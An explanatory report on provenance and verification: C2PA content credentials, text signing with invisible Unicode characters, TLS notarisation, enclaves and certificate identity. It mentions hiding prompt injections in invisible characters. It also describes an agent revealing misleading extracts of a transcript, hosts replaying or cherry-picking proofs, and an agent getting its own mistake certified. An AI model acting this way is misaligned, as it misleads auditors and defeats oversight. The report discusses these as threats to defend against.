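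Before these lists existed, checkers relied on an interim trust list. It closed to new certificates on 1 January 2026, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*. Certificates already on it keep working until they expire, and content signed before then will still count as valid under the old rules. During the transition, checkers may use both lists but must distinguish between them.

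Two tools can therefore disagree about the same file. The Content Authenticity Initiative says that Verify, the C2PA's own public checking tool, still uses the interim list. A product that obtained its first certificate after the freeze could pass in conforming software while Verify failed to recognise it. A provenance record should name the trust list and its version, because readers cannot tell from "trusted" alone which authorities the checker accepted.

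### A valid signature on a false photograph

In 2025, a flaw in Nikon's Z6III camera let misleading files pass every check. Nikon had recently added Content Credentials to the camera. The photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which blends several pictures into one, accepted an existing file from a camera without Content Credentials. The Z6III then signed the result as if it were its own photograph. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

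The hash matched, the signature was genuine, the certificate belonged to the camera and nobody had stolen a key, but the claim that the camera had captured the scene was false. The check verified that the camera had signed the file, but it could not confirm what had been in front of the lens. Even a camera without this flaw will sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated picture. Similarly, if an intruder logs in to the regulator's publishing system and uploads a notice with a 400 mg dose, the system will sign it.

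Revoking certificates is an imprecise remedy for such flaws. It withdraws support from honest photographs signed with the same certificates, because a checker can't tell them from the false ones by their signatures. It may also miss some false photographs, because time-stamps let a checker accept signatures made before the revocation. Accepting them is right if a thief took the key on a known date, since earlier signatures are genuine, but not if the camera was faulty from the day it started signing.

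### Signing text

An image file has places where software can store extra data, but a plain text file contains nothing except its characters. Version 2.3 therefore lets software store the extra data in characters that do not appear on the screen.

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 variation selectors. These are characters that normally follow another character and set its form, such as the colour or black-and-white version of an emoji. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each selector can represent one byte, and a sequence of selectors can encode a whole manifest. The 4,213-byte manifest from the earlier example would add more than 4,000 invisible characters to the end of a notice that may be only a few lines long.

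Version 2.4 provides three methods for text, according to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. Encypher wrote the C2PA's text specification and sells signing services.

| Method | Where the manifest goes | If somebody copies the visible words |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured text | In invisible characters at the end | It survives if the selection includes the end |
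| Structured text, such as source code or Markdown | In a marked block inside a comment or the file's header, as a link or as encoded data | It survives only if the selection includes the block |
| HTML | In the head of the page, as a link or as encoded data | It is lost |

Publishers should use invisible characters only where no other method is feasible, according to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library for this method. For web pages, Encypher lists a link to an external manifest as the preferred option.

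Even if the manifest survives copying, the check passes only if the copied text matches the hash. If someone copies one sentence from the middle of the regulator's notice, the copy has no manifest and is therefore unsigned. If someone copies only the last paragraph, the copy includes the manifest, but the manifest describes a longer text, so the check fails even though every copied word is accurate. Encypher's software also reports an error when someone pastes two signed notices into one document, because it finds more than one invisible manifest. People often quote only part of a text, so many failed checks on text will be false alarms.

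The methods also differ in how much change they tolerate. In the invisible-character method, the checker removes the manifest and converts the remaining text to a standard Unicode form before computing the hash, so an é stored as one character gives the same result as an e followed by a separate accent. The conversion does not undo other edits, so the check fails if a program replaces straight quotation marks with curly ones. In the structured method, the checker hashes the file's raw bytes, so even changing Windows line endings to Unix ones makes the check fail.

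Unicode's standard normalisation forms preserve variation selectors, but filters that keep only ASCII characters or strip invisible characters delete them. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, removing the manifest leaves the visible text unchanged, so a reader would see no sign that the notice had ever been signed. A program that reduces a web page to its visible text discards an HTML manifest along with the rest of the page's head. Splitting documents into passages for retrieval causes similar losses.

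The people who maintain Unicode have objected to the invisible method. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, argue that it uses valid characters in a way that breaks the standard's rules for variation selectors. They concede that it is unlikely to disrupt searching or displaying text. They also suggest that the hurry is due to the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content, including text, in a machine-readable form. The Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026) record that the committee discussed fragility, security and conformance at length in January, then recommended a formal liaison with the C2PA.

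A more serious threat to the method came in March, when Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, proposed that software should display any misplaced selector as a missing character, usually an empty box. They proposed this because attackers can use invisible characters to hide prompt injections from the user. Under their definitions, a selector is misplaced unless it directly follows a suitable visible character. The C2PA's run of selectors starts after an invisible marker, so all of them would be misplaced, and software that followed the proposal would show thousands of boxes at the end of the regulator's short notice.

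A filter that removes hidden instructions will also remove a hidden signature, and this conflict is hard to avoid. To depend less on the hidden signature, a publisher can sign a PDF or web page and keep it at a stable address, where systems can check quotations against it.

### Who signs, and who may prefer not to

News organisations helped shape the standard through the Project Origin Alliance, one of the groups the C2PA credits. The BBC's fact-checking team, BBC Verify, began attaching Content Credentials to some of its pictures and videos in 2024.

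The British government began a trial on some of its own digital content in October 2026. In the announcement, Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, officials invite the public, journalists and fact-checkers to use free tools such as Adobe's Inspect to look up who created a file, whether somebody edited it or used AI, and whether it came from an official government channel. The last check works only if the certificate names the government or the user knows whose it is some other way. Officials also want to show that nobody has changed the content misleadingly. The hash can reveal a change, but a person still has to judge whether it is misleading.

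Because the trial covers only some content, a missing credential is not evidence that a government video is fake. That would change if the government announced that it signed everything it published.

Some people have good reasons not to sign. WITNESS, an organisation that helps people film human rights abuses, has warned that provenance data could expose those who record them. It is also concerned that audiences will distrust footage without credentials, including footage from people who cannot safely use them. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, has raised concerns about the personal information the system can collect and share. These privacy concerns are plausible, since the C2PA's own introductory example is a photograph whose manifest includes details of the camera and its GPS location.

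The C2PA responds that the system is opt-in and that creators should control what goes into the record. Version 2.0 removed identified people from the metadata about assertions, and later signers can redact details such as a location. The C2PA also strongly encourages software makers to let creators choose whether to include certain data.

This protects names and locations better than it prevents others from linking a person's files. If someone signs two photographs with the same key, then publishes one openly and the other anonymously, the shared key could reveal who took the anonymous one. The C2PA also only encourages this protection and doesn't require it, and an opt-in standard cannot stop a government or platform from making signatures compulsory. AI systems can at least avoid adding to the pressure to sign by not treating footage as suspect just because it is unsigned.

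### When signatures age

People may go on using a dosage notice long after the certificate used to sign it has expired. Suppose the regulator signs the notice in March 2027 with a certificate that expires that December. An auditor who opens the file in 2031 needs to know whether the regulator signed it before the certificate expired. The regulator's software can write a signing time in the manifest, but this is not good evidence, because a thief who obtained the old key in 2030 could write any date.

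A time-stamp from an independent authority lets the auditor confirm that the certificate was valid at signing, even if it has since expired, as the Content Authenticity Initiative explains. During signing, the regulator's software sends a hash to the authority, which returns a signed statement of the time. The C2PA keeps a separate trust list for these authorities. Without a time-stamp, the auditor can only check the certificate against the current date, so the signature fails once the certificate has expired.

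If a camera is offline when it takes a picture, other software can add a time-stamp later, which the C2PA describes as "proof of existence". This time-stamp shows only that the picture and its manifest existed by the date it was added, so it is of little use if the certificate had already expired by then.

Time-stamps give less protection if somebody breaks the signature algorithm. Version 2.3 allows seven algorithms for signing claims, of which three are forms of RSA and four use elliptic curves. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break all seven by working out the private key from the public key, which is in every certificate. A forger could then sign a notice giving a 400 mg dose in the regulator's name.

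The genuine notice would still have its time-stamp from 2027, before the break, and an honest authority would not backdate a stamp for the forger. But the time-stamp is also a signature. If it depends on the broken algorithm, the forger can make one for any date, and the auditor can no longer tell the two notices apart. An archivist can prevent this by adding a new time-stamp, made with a stronger algorithm, over the old signature and time-stamp. The archivist must do this before the old algorithm fails, because afterwards nobody can be sure that the record is genuine.

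If the hash function were broken so that a forger could write a false notice with the same hash as the genuine one, the regulator's signature would pass on both, as the clinic's did on OPEN 9 and NOPE 9. The original time-stamp would also pass on both, so it would not help the auditor tell them apart.

The C2PA would also have to decide how checkers should treat old files. It keeps a list of algorithms allowed for new signatures and a list of deprecated ones, which checkers must still accept on existing files. The deprecated list is empty in version 2.3. Moving a broken algorithm to that list would keep genuine old files valid, but forgers could back-date new files to pass the check. Removing the algorithm from both lists would stop these forgeries, but genuine files that relied on it would also fail the check.

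These questions became more urgent in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing them means changing algorithms. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, which rest on different mathematics.

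The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods, so publishers cannot tell from the statement whether any of the C2PA's seven algorithms are affected. Version 2.3 does not allow any of NIST's post-quantum signature algorithms, so a publisher following it cannot yet switch. Elsewhere, the move to post-quantum cryptography is speeding up. Three days earlier, Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies had backed US government guidance to adopt the NIST standards as soon as possible, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

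A new signature algorithm may be insecure even if it was designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens one such algorithm, HAWK. The attack was found with the model Claude Mythos Preview and does not currently affect any systems in use.

Changing algorithms is harder for publishers of signed files than for websites. A website that replaces its certificate protects its next connection. A publisher can sign its originals again or give them new time-stamps, but copies that other people have already saved will keep the old signatures.

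## How can an AI system prove what a website or tool returned?

Most web pages and tool results are unsigned, so an AI system can verify who published them only through the connection it used to fetch them. If an auditor asks a year later whether a medicines regulator's page gave 40 mg as the maximum daily dose, the operator can produce only its own saved copy.

### Why a secure connection leaves no proof

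AI systems and browsers reach websites through TLS, the protocol behind addresses that begin with https. The server uses its certificate's private key only at the start of a connection, to sign a record of the exchange in which the two computers agree on secret keys. After that, both computers protect the data with those shared keys, which is much faster than signing it, so the server never signs the page itself.

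The shared keys protect the page with a tag that only someone who knows the secret can compute. Suppose the regulator's server and the AI system share the secret number 23, and the rule is to multiply the dose by the secret and keep the remainder after division by 97. For a dose of 40, 40 × 23 = 920, which leaves 47. The server sends "40, tag 47", and the system gets the same result, so it knows that nobody changed the dose on the way. But the system knows the secret too. It can work out that 400 × 23 = 9,200 leaves 82, and write "400, tag 82" in its records. An auditor who is given both the secret and the records will find that the tag is correct, and cannot tell whether the server or the system computed it. (Real tags use rules that don't let an eavesdropper work out the secret, but both ends can still compute them.)

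TLS gives even the reader only limited assurance. Backman, Richer and Sporny (2024) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures* that it protects only a single connection, while the path to a website may consist of several. A site may sit behind a gateway that ends the reader's connection and opens another to the real server, and some companies inspect their employees' traffic in the same way. Neither the reader nor the server can see what happens between the two connections.

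Engineers have three main ways to produce evidence that outsiders can check. The server can sign its response, a notary can take part in the connection, or the program that fetches the page can run on hardware that reports which code it ran.

### Signed responses

The simplest way to prove what a server returned is for the server to sign it. RFC 9421, an IETF standard by Backman and colleagues, describes how. The server hashes the body of its response and puts the hash in a header, one of the labelled lines that precede the body. It then lists the parts of the message to be signed, such as the status code and the hash, in a strict format, signs the list and attaches the signature. The checker rebuilds the list from the message it received and checks the signature against it. Because the signature covers only the listed parts, it stays valid if a gateway reorders headers or converts the message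 to a newer version of HTTP.

This flexibility means the checker has to look at which parts of the response the server signed. If the regulator's server signs the status code but leaves out the hash of the body, anyone can replace 40 mg with 400 mg and the signature will still be valid. The standard also uses "signature" for tags made with a shared secret, which have the same weakness as TLS. Backman and colleagues leave each application to specify which parts it requires, which algorithms it accepts and how to find the signer's key. Two services that both follow the standard may therefore offer quite different evidence.

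A signed response should also be tied to the request. "40 mg" means little if nobody can tell which drug the system asked about. The standard lets a server include parts of the request in what it signs. *Issue with http sig request/response binding*, a record from the drafting of the FAPI 2 security profile, shows that the profile's section on HTTP signatures was removed until the IETF had fixed a problem with the link between request and response.

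A signed response can show what a server returned to a particular request, whereas a signed article shows what a publisher wrote. A third party needs to trust only the server and whoever confirmed that the signing key belongs to it. Signing takes very little computation. Bondar estimates that a server can make about 70,000 signatures a second with Ed25519, a common algorithm. But every website has to adopt the method, and a site has little reason to give readers lasting proof of its mistakes. An AI system can request a signature with a header that the standard defines for this purpose, but it can't make the site provide one.

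### Notaries and zero-knowledge proofs

Web proofs, also called notarised TLS transcripts, don't require the website's cooperation. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) uses them to let outsiders check what an AI agent did without trusting the company that hosts it. The paper cites cases in which developers impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain.

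The method withholds the full set of secret keys from the agent's software until forgery is no longer possible. The software and a separate notary open the connection together, each holding part of the keys. The website handles this as an ordinary connection. Neither party can complete the session alone, so the agent cannot compute a valid authentication tag for text the website never sent. The notary handles only encrypted data and does not learn what the page contains or which site it came from. When the session ends, the notary signs a commitment, a short value that fixes the whole transcript without revealing it. The agent can then show chosen parts of the transcript to an auditor, who checks them against the notary's signature and the website's public key.

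Revealing only part of an exchange with a website or tool protects passwords and private prompts, but it also allows misleading extracts. For example, an agent could reveal "maximum 40 mg" and hide "for adults", and its proof would still be valid. An auditor should insist on seeing the whole passage.

A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact about data without revealing the data, can hide even more. With DECO, an earlier protocol, a bank customer can prove that their balance exceeds some amount without disclosing the balance. A second party is still needed during the connection, because someone could otherwise construct a zero-knowledge proof about a forged transcript. In DECO, the checker is that second party. The result convinces the checker, but anyone else has to trust the checker.

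Grigor and colleagues timed TLSNotary, an open implementation, by sending 500-byte requests to five commercial language models and receiving replies of about 1 kilobyte. They compared it with direct calls and with a proxy running on secure hardware. The average times per message, in seconds, were as follows.

| Model | Direct call | Hardware proxy | Notary, 1st message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
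| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |

The paper's abstract puts the overhead at "typically under 3×" the time of a direct call. This holds for every model on the first message, but only for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the 32nd, when Mistral 3B takes almost eight times as long as a direct call. The notary adds a similar delay whichever model is answering, 0.6 to 1.1 seconds on the first message and 4.3 to 5.2 seconds on the 32nd, so the multiple is larger for models that respond faster. The delay grows because each request to a language model resends the whole conversation, and a notarised connection takes longer when more data passes through it.

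Fetching a web page does not involve resending a conversation, so the early figures are a better guide to how long it would take. They are still slightly too low. A single notarised call to Mistral 8B took 2.93 seconds in total, probably because that figure includes opening the notarised connection, which in a longer session can happen while the model is working on the previous message. Web pages are also often much larger than 1 kilobyte. The public notary in the tests accepted at most 16 kilobytes of downloaded data per session, and the researchers' own notary accepted at most 64 kilobytes, so many ordinary pages would not fit.

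The proof can be trusted only if the notary is honest, because a notary that colludes with the agent's host can sign a transcript of a conversation that never took place. Grigor and colleagues suggest splitting the role among several organisations, or running the notary on secure hardware, which lengthened a session of 32 messages from 136 to 152 seconds. They also acknowledge that their system does not protect against replay. For example, if the regulator has cut the maximum dose from 60 mg to 40 mg, a host that kept last year's proof can present 60 mg as the answer, and every check will pass. A host can also query a price service ten times and submit only the most favourable proof.

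A web proof shows what a service returned, but not how the service produced it. In principle, a service could also prove its calculation cryptographically, but this is far too slow for language models. Grigor and colleagues cite about 15 seconds per output for a network with only 61,000 parameters, which is far smaller than a modern model.

### Hardware that reports its code

The remaining remedy leaves TLS as it is and puts the shared keys where the operator cannot reach them. It uses confidential computing hardware to run a program in a shielded area called an enclave. The program connects to the regulator's website, fetches the notice and hashes it. The hardware then signs a report containing a measurement of the program and the hash the program supplied. An auditor who trusts the hardware's manufacturer can conclude that this program received this text.

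The auditor also needs to know what the program does. A fetching program that accepted any certificate, or let the operator edit pages before hashing them, would still produce valid reports. Someone has to read the source code and confirm that the compiled program's measurement matches the one in the report.

This method is much faster than a notary. In tests by Grigor and colleagues, a proxy in an enclave added between almost nothing and 18 percent to the time of a direct call. But the proxy handles everything in readable form, so any secrets are only as safe as the enclave, and researchers have repeatedly extracted data and keys from enclaves. A public dosage notice contains no secrets, but a stolen signing key would still make the evidence worthless, because its holder could sign reports about pages that no enclave had fetched.

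Grigor and colleagues chose between the two methods this way when they built VeriTrade, a demonstration agent that trades on a cryptocurrency exchange. It fetches public prices through the enclave, but uses a notary for its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 because they include an access key and may include private prompts. A trading decision takes 5.8 seconds on average with the notary and would take 4.2 with an enclave. The delay hardly matters for an agent that trades occasionally, but it would matter a good deal for a search assistant that reads 30 pages before answering.

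### Does a trusted tool make its output more trustworthy?

People can easily mistake proof that a tool returned something for a reason to believe what it returned. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) separates the two. It describes a gate that Metere's company, Enclawed, built so its agent could use Google's MCP servers for email and calendars. The gate checks a signed statement of a server's identity and clearance, if the server publishes one, and then lets the agent call only the tools on an approved list. It does not check the content that passes through it, so an approved Gmail server will still deliver an email from a scammer.

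*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) makes the general argument that passing a claim through a tool's interface adds nothing to its warrant. The paper defines a claim's warrant as the observations that support it and the accepted rules of inference that lead from them to the claim. A step therefore adds warrant only if it contributes a new observation or a new validated rule. Yet agent software commonly adds every tool result to the conversation as an observation, whether it came from a thermometer or from another language model. In the paper's example, a medical "expert" tool is just a second model behind an interface. It returns "Pneumonia, prescribe amoxicillin", a guess with a confidence of 0.65, and the agent's software records the guess as a fact about the patient.

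From this they derive a "theorem of inevitable self-licensing". They assume that the software treats the agent's statements and its tools' results as the same kind of thing, that it accepts any tool result as an observation, and that text written by models can affect which statements the agent asserts. If one model proposes a diagnosis and consults a tool that contains another model, the second model's opinion counts as an observation and raises the status of the diagnosis, so one model's output has been used to support another's. They argue that better models would not help, because an excellent guess is still a guess. Their remedy is to label each tool as an observer (a sensor or database), a computation (such as sorting) or a generator (a language model), and never to accept a generator's output as an observation.

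The proof is sound, but it is short because its assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. The paper includes no experiments. Its narrow claim, that an interface adds no support by itself, is hard to dispute. Its wider claim, that one model's review of another's work is "structurally unsound", is too strong. Suppose the first model's diagnoses are right 80 percent of the time, and the second model approves 90 percent of the right ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Of 100 diagnoses, it approves 72 right ones and 6 wrong ones, so an approved diagnosis is right about 92 percent of the time. The review adds evidence even though nobody examined the patient again. If the second model approved everything, the figure would remain at 80 percent.

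Romanchuk and Bondar would reply that their definition of warrant does not include a model's reliability. The theorem then still holds, but it is less useful, since an operator deciding whether to rely on a diagnosis cares how often such diagnoses are right. It is still a good rule for designers that any extra trust in a tool's result must come from evidence about that tool, and never from the mere fact that a tool produced it.

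### A worked design: Warrant Certificate Authorities

Two months later, Bondar proposed a system that would attach such evidence to every tool result. The proposal, *Warrant Certificate Authorities*, is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF, and is not a standard. Bondar is its only author and lists no organisation. The draft was due to expire on 2 September 2026, and there appears to be no later version. Its detailed design is worth studying, but it is not a sign of where the industry is going.

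The design adapts website certificates to sources of data. A root authority certifies authorities for particular fields, such as health or law, which in turn certify individual sources after checking the organisation behind each one. Bondar's examples include a drug-interaction service at the US Food and Drug Administration and an interface to PubMed, the index of medical papers. Software called the provenance layer sits between the agent and its sources. It looks up the source in a register, forwards the agent's question, checks the signature on the reply and the source's certificate, records the exchange in a log, and then gives the reply to the agent. If a check fails, the layer withholds the data from the agent.

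For each reply, the source signs this value:

H(query || response || timestamp || nonce || agent identity)

H is the SHA-256 hash function, and the double bars mean that the source joins the fields end to end. A nonce is a random value that the agent creates for a single question. Each field prevents a different kind of misuse.

| Field | Example | What someone could do if the source did not sign it |
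|---|---|---|
| Query | Maximum daily dose of drug A? | Present the reply as the answer for drug B |
| Response | 40 mg | Change the dose |
| Timestamp | 12 February 2026, 14:30 | Present an old reply as a current one |
| Nonce | A fresh random value of at least 16 bytes | Replay an earlier reply when the agent asks again |
| Agent identity | The hospital's medical adviser | Pass off a reply to one agent as a reply to another |

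The source also has to put each field's length before the field. Without the lengths, the query "dose4" with the response "0" would produce the same string as the query "dose" with the response "40", and one signature would be valid for both.

The nonce protects the agent better than it protects an outsider. The agent has just generated the value, so a reply that contains it must be new. An auditor cannot tell from one signed reply how many others the operator discarded. Bondar relies on the log for that. Every entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so deleting a reply breaks the chain. An operator who controls the entire log could still rebuild the chain from the deletion onward, unless an outside party holds a copy of the latest hash. The draft recommends publishing that hash in an external log but does not require it.

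Operators can adopt the design at one of four levels. Level 0 has no provenance, and Bondar places most of today's agents there. At level 1, software records which source returned what but may not check any signatures, so the sources remain unverified. At level 2, certified sources sign their replies and the provenance layer checks the signatures. Level 3 adds the chained log, allows the agent to reach outside data only through the provenance layer, and requires protection against agents that write to their own sources. Bondar considers level 1 enough for general information retrieval and level 2 enough for business intelligence, and calls for level 3 in medical decision support, legal research and financial trading.

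Each higher level takes more work and narrows what the agent can read. Data without a valid certificate gets a warrant of zero, and the provenance layer rejects sources that are not in the register. A level 3 agent would therefore give the regulator's unsigned web page the same zero warrant as an anonymous post, even though a system can verify the page through TLS. Both permitted signature algorithms use elliptic curves, so a source that wants post-quantum signatures cannot follow the draft as written.

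### When an agent reads its own words back

A certified source can return something that the agent itself put there. Suppose a hospital's assistant misreads a doctor's note, concludes that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and writes the allergy into the patient's record. A week later it queries the records system, which is a registered source with a valid certificate, and gets back "allergic to penicillin" with a genuine signature. The provenance layer then certifies the assistant's own mistake as information from the hospital's records.

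Romanchuk and Bondar listed database queries among the tools whose results are true observations. The loop shows that this label is also unreliable, because a database contains whatever people and programs have written into it.

Bondar used a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified description of a system can reach, to test whether an agent could get its own statement certified. When the rules barred the agent from writing to, controlling or influencing any registered source, the checker explored 286 states and found none in which this happened. It found a three-step counterexample when the rules allowed writing, in which the agent generates a statement, writes it to a source, then queries the source and gets the statement back with a warrant above zero.

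The counterexample is the more useful result, since anyone can reproduce its three steps in a real system. The clean run shows that the rules are consistent in a very small model, but not that a real agent follows them. The condition about influence is hard to meet, because an agent that answers emails, files reports or posts online may affect what a source contains next month, even without permission to write to it.

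Operators at level 3 must use at least one of three safeguards. The first is to give the agent read-only access. Bondar calls this the strongest, but it rules out many useful assistants, including the one at the hospital. The second is to have the provenance layer assign zero warrant when an agent reads back data it wrote. This requires the source to record who wrote each item, and it doesn't cover other agents, so the hospital's billing assistant would still get the full certificate if it read the false allergy. The third is to put the agent's writing through an institutional process, such as peer review, before the source may return it with a certificate. Level 2 requires none of these safeguards, so a business intelligence system could meet its recommended level and still certify its own guesses.

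### Does certifying sources avoid judging content?

Bondar's central claim is that certifying sources avoids the problems of certifying content. A content checker must decide where one claim ends and the next begins, settle on a standard form for each, and judge them one by one. Under a heavy load, reviewers start to approve claims as a formality. People also come to trust the "certified" label itself, so a weak claim that gets the label seems more credible than it is. A source authority checks an organisation at registration and at each renewal, normally within a year, and never has to assess an individual answer.

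The argument about workload is persuasive, because a health authority can examine a few hundred organisations a year far more carefully than any reviewer can examine millions of replies. But the objection to labels also applies to sources. Bondar introduces the problem with the example of a trusted interface that returns a claim from a retracted study. PubMed indexes other people's papers, some of which journals later retract. If its certified interface returned a retracted paper, the signature and certificate would be valid, and the claim would reach the agent with PubMed's institutional standing. The agent would at least know that the claim came through PubMed, and an auditor could find the original reply in the log, but the draft treats incorrect data from a registered source as out of scope.

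The design still depends on judgements about content in some places. A source's warrant holds only within its field, so someone has to read each question to decide whether it belongs to, for example, pharmacology or genomics. Bondar lists mismatches between a source's field and the question among the things the system does not prevent. The peer review that would break the writing loop is also a form of content checking, and at high volume it could become the same ritual approval.

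The draft's rule for chains of sources is also too generous. It gives a reply that has passed through several sources the warrant of the weakest one. Suppose a regulator's figures are right 90 percent of the time, and a pharmacy service copies them correctly 90 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, and we ignore the rare case in which one corrects the other, the result is right 81 percent of the time, which is worse than either source alone. Bondar describes warrant as a structure, not a number, but the draft takes minimums and assigns zeros without explaining how to compare one institution's standing with another's.

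Certifying sources prevents one form of laundering, because an unregistered tool can no longer gain credibility from the interface that delivers its reply, and no one can alter a registered source's reply unnoticed. The source and whoever relies on it must still judge the content. The tool labels that Romanchuk and Bondar proposed would supply some of the missing information if the source also stated in each signed reply whether it had observed the answer, calculated it, copied it from someone else or had a language model write it. The source would be grading itself, as telephone companies do, but a false label under its own signature would be evidence against it.

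## How do institutions establish who stands behind a source?

A public key or domain name does not identify anyone until somebody has connected it to a person or organisation. If an AI system finds the 40 mg dosage notice on a website, TLS can show which domain the page came from. The system still needs a reason to believe that the medicines regulator runs that domain. Certification authorities, government registrars, scholarly registries and trade bodies all provide such reasons, but they ask for very different evidence.

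### Domain certificates and company certificates

Nearly all website certificates confirm only that the applicant controlled the domain. The certificate authority typically gives the applicant a random value, which the applicant publishes on the website or in the domain's records to prove control. Software can automate this process. ISRG (2025), the non-profit that runs the free certificate authority Let's Encrypt, reported that it often issued ten million certificates a day and was on track to reach a billion active sites.

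An extended validation (EV) certificate also names the legal entity that controls the site. The rules are set out in *EV Guidelines 2.0.4* from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certification authorities and browser makers. The certification authority confirms that the company legally exists, usually through the government agency that registered it. It must also confirm that the person approving the request may act for the company, and someone other than that person must provide the confirmation. Letters from lawyers or accountants can support an application. Under the guidelines, the certificate gives no assurance that the company is honest, obeys the law or is doing business.

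Few website owners buy these certificates. According to TechnologyChecker.io's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), 96.8 percent of the certificates logged in the first quarter of 2026 confirmed only the domain. Of the 10.9 billion logged, 188,610 were EV certificates, about 1 in 58,000. Sites with short-lived certificates appear in the logs more often, so the difference is smaller when counted by website. Even so, an AI system that accepted only sites with EV certificates would exclude almost the whole web.

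Certificates also go out of date, because companies dissolve and domains change hands. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts the maximum lifetime of a certificate in steps from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. An authority may reuse an earlier check when it issues a new certificate, so the evidence can be older than the certificate. SSL.com's *The 200-Day Certificate Deadline Is Coming* lists the limits on lifetime and reuse in force since March 2026, and their sum is the greatest possible age of the check behind a valid certificate.

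| What the authority checked | Period | Reuse limit (days) | Certificate lifetime (days) | Oldest possible check (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the domain | Before March 2026 | 398 | 398 | 796 |
| Control of the domain | Now | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Control of the domain | From March 2029 | 10 | 47 | 57 |
| Legal identity | Now | 398 | 200 | 598 |
| Legal identity | From March 2029 | 398 | 47 | 445 |

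Extended Validation (EV) certificates have the same maximum lifetime as other certificates, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026) deleted outdated figures that suggested otherwise. By 2029, the evidence of who controls a domain will be at most two months old, but the evidence of which company is behind it could still be well over a year old.

An authority can revoke a certificate before it expires, and in some circumstances it must do so within 24 hours. The CA/Browser Forum concedes that revocation works poorly. To check whether a certificate has been revoked, a browser has to query a separate service, which may be slow, out of date or unreachable. Expiry needs no such query, which is one of the Forum's reasons for shortening certificate lifetimes.

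### The second "Stripe, Inc"

Stripe is a large payments company incorporated in Delaware. In December 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered another company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained an Extended Validation (EV) certificate for it from the certificate authority Comodo. Carroll said this took less than an hour's work and about $177, in a passage quoted in Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018). Willison's *Extended Validation is Broken* lists the costs as $100 for incorporation and $77 for the certificate. Apple's Safari browser at that time displayed the company's name instead of the web address, so Safari users who visited stripe.ian.sh saw "Stripe, Inc", just as they would on the payments company's own site.

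Everything in the certificate was true, but Comodo revoked it in March 2018. Sectigo's *On Comodo CA’s Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* (2018) gives the company's account. Carroll had posted an image of what looked like two identical sites, one of them the real Stripe, and had openly chosen the name for its potential to confuse. An employee decided that this broke the ban on impersonation. Senior managers later concluded that Carroll had made no known attempt to deceive anyone. They apologised, offered a new certificate and admitted that staff had no instructions for such a case.

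Carroll had meanwhile obtained a second certificate, from GoDaddy, with money from another security researcher, Scott Helme. GoDaddy revoked it overnight. Helme points out in *The power to revoke lies with the CA* that the official reason, that the site had ceased operation, was false.

The rules required revocation if information in a certificate was "inaccurate or misleading", and people on a Mozilla mailing list disagreed about whether a certificate issued to Stripe, Inc of Kentucky was misleading. Eric Mill argued that it correctly described a registered company, so revoking it was wrong. Hardeman (2018), in *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky*, replied that a true statement can mislead, because people who recognise the name Stripe expect the payments company. Ryan Sleevi asked whether a small company should lose its certificate whenever a more popular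 company with the same name wanted one. Certificates had no formal procedure for such disputes like the one for domain names.

Mill was right about the certificate, and Hardeman was right about its effect on visitors. An EV certificate gives a company's name, address, place of incorporation and registration number, but Safari displayed only the name. Kentucky's register, which now lists both companies, shows why the other details matter. Carroll's company is listed as inactive, with the number 1004132 (Kentucky Secretary of State, *Stripe, Inc*). The payments company has the number 1034783, and its state of origin is Delaware (Kentucky Secretary of State, *Annual Report*, 2024). Software can easily compare these numbers if somebody has first recorded the right one.

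Helme instead drew a lesson about the power of certificate authorities, which can effectively take a website offline by revoking its certificate. Helme suspected that both companies had acted to protect their reputations, and would allow revocation only when the certificate's holder asks for it or somebody else proves that they have the private key. That rule would prevent arbitrary decisions but leave a real impostor with a valid certificate. A published dispute procedure would deal with both problems better.

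Browser makers responded by making company names less prominent. Hunt reported in *Extended validation certificates are dead* that Safari on iPhones stopped showing them in 2018. Chrome and Firefox moved them out of the address bar in 2019.

### Government domains and scholarly identifiers

Some registries limit who may join. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs the .gov domain and accepts only American government bodies. Each applicant must describe the body it represents and get a senior official's approval, and CISA reviews the request. Registration lasts a year at a time, and CISA can suspend a domain whose holder breaks the rules. CISA also publishes a list that matches each domain to an organisation, so an AI system can look up the holder.

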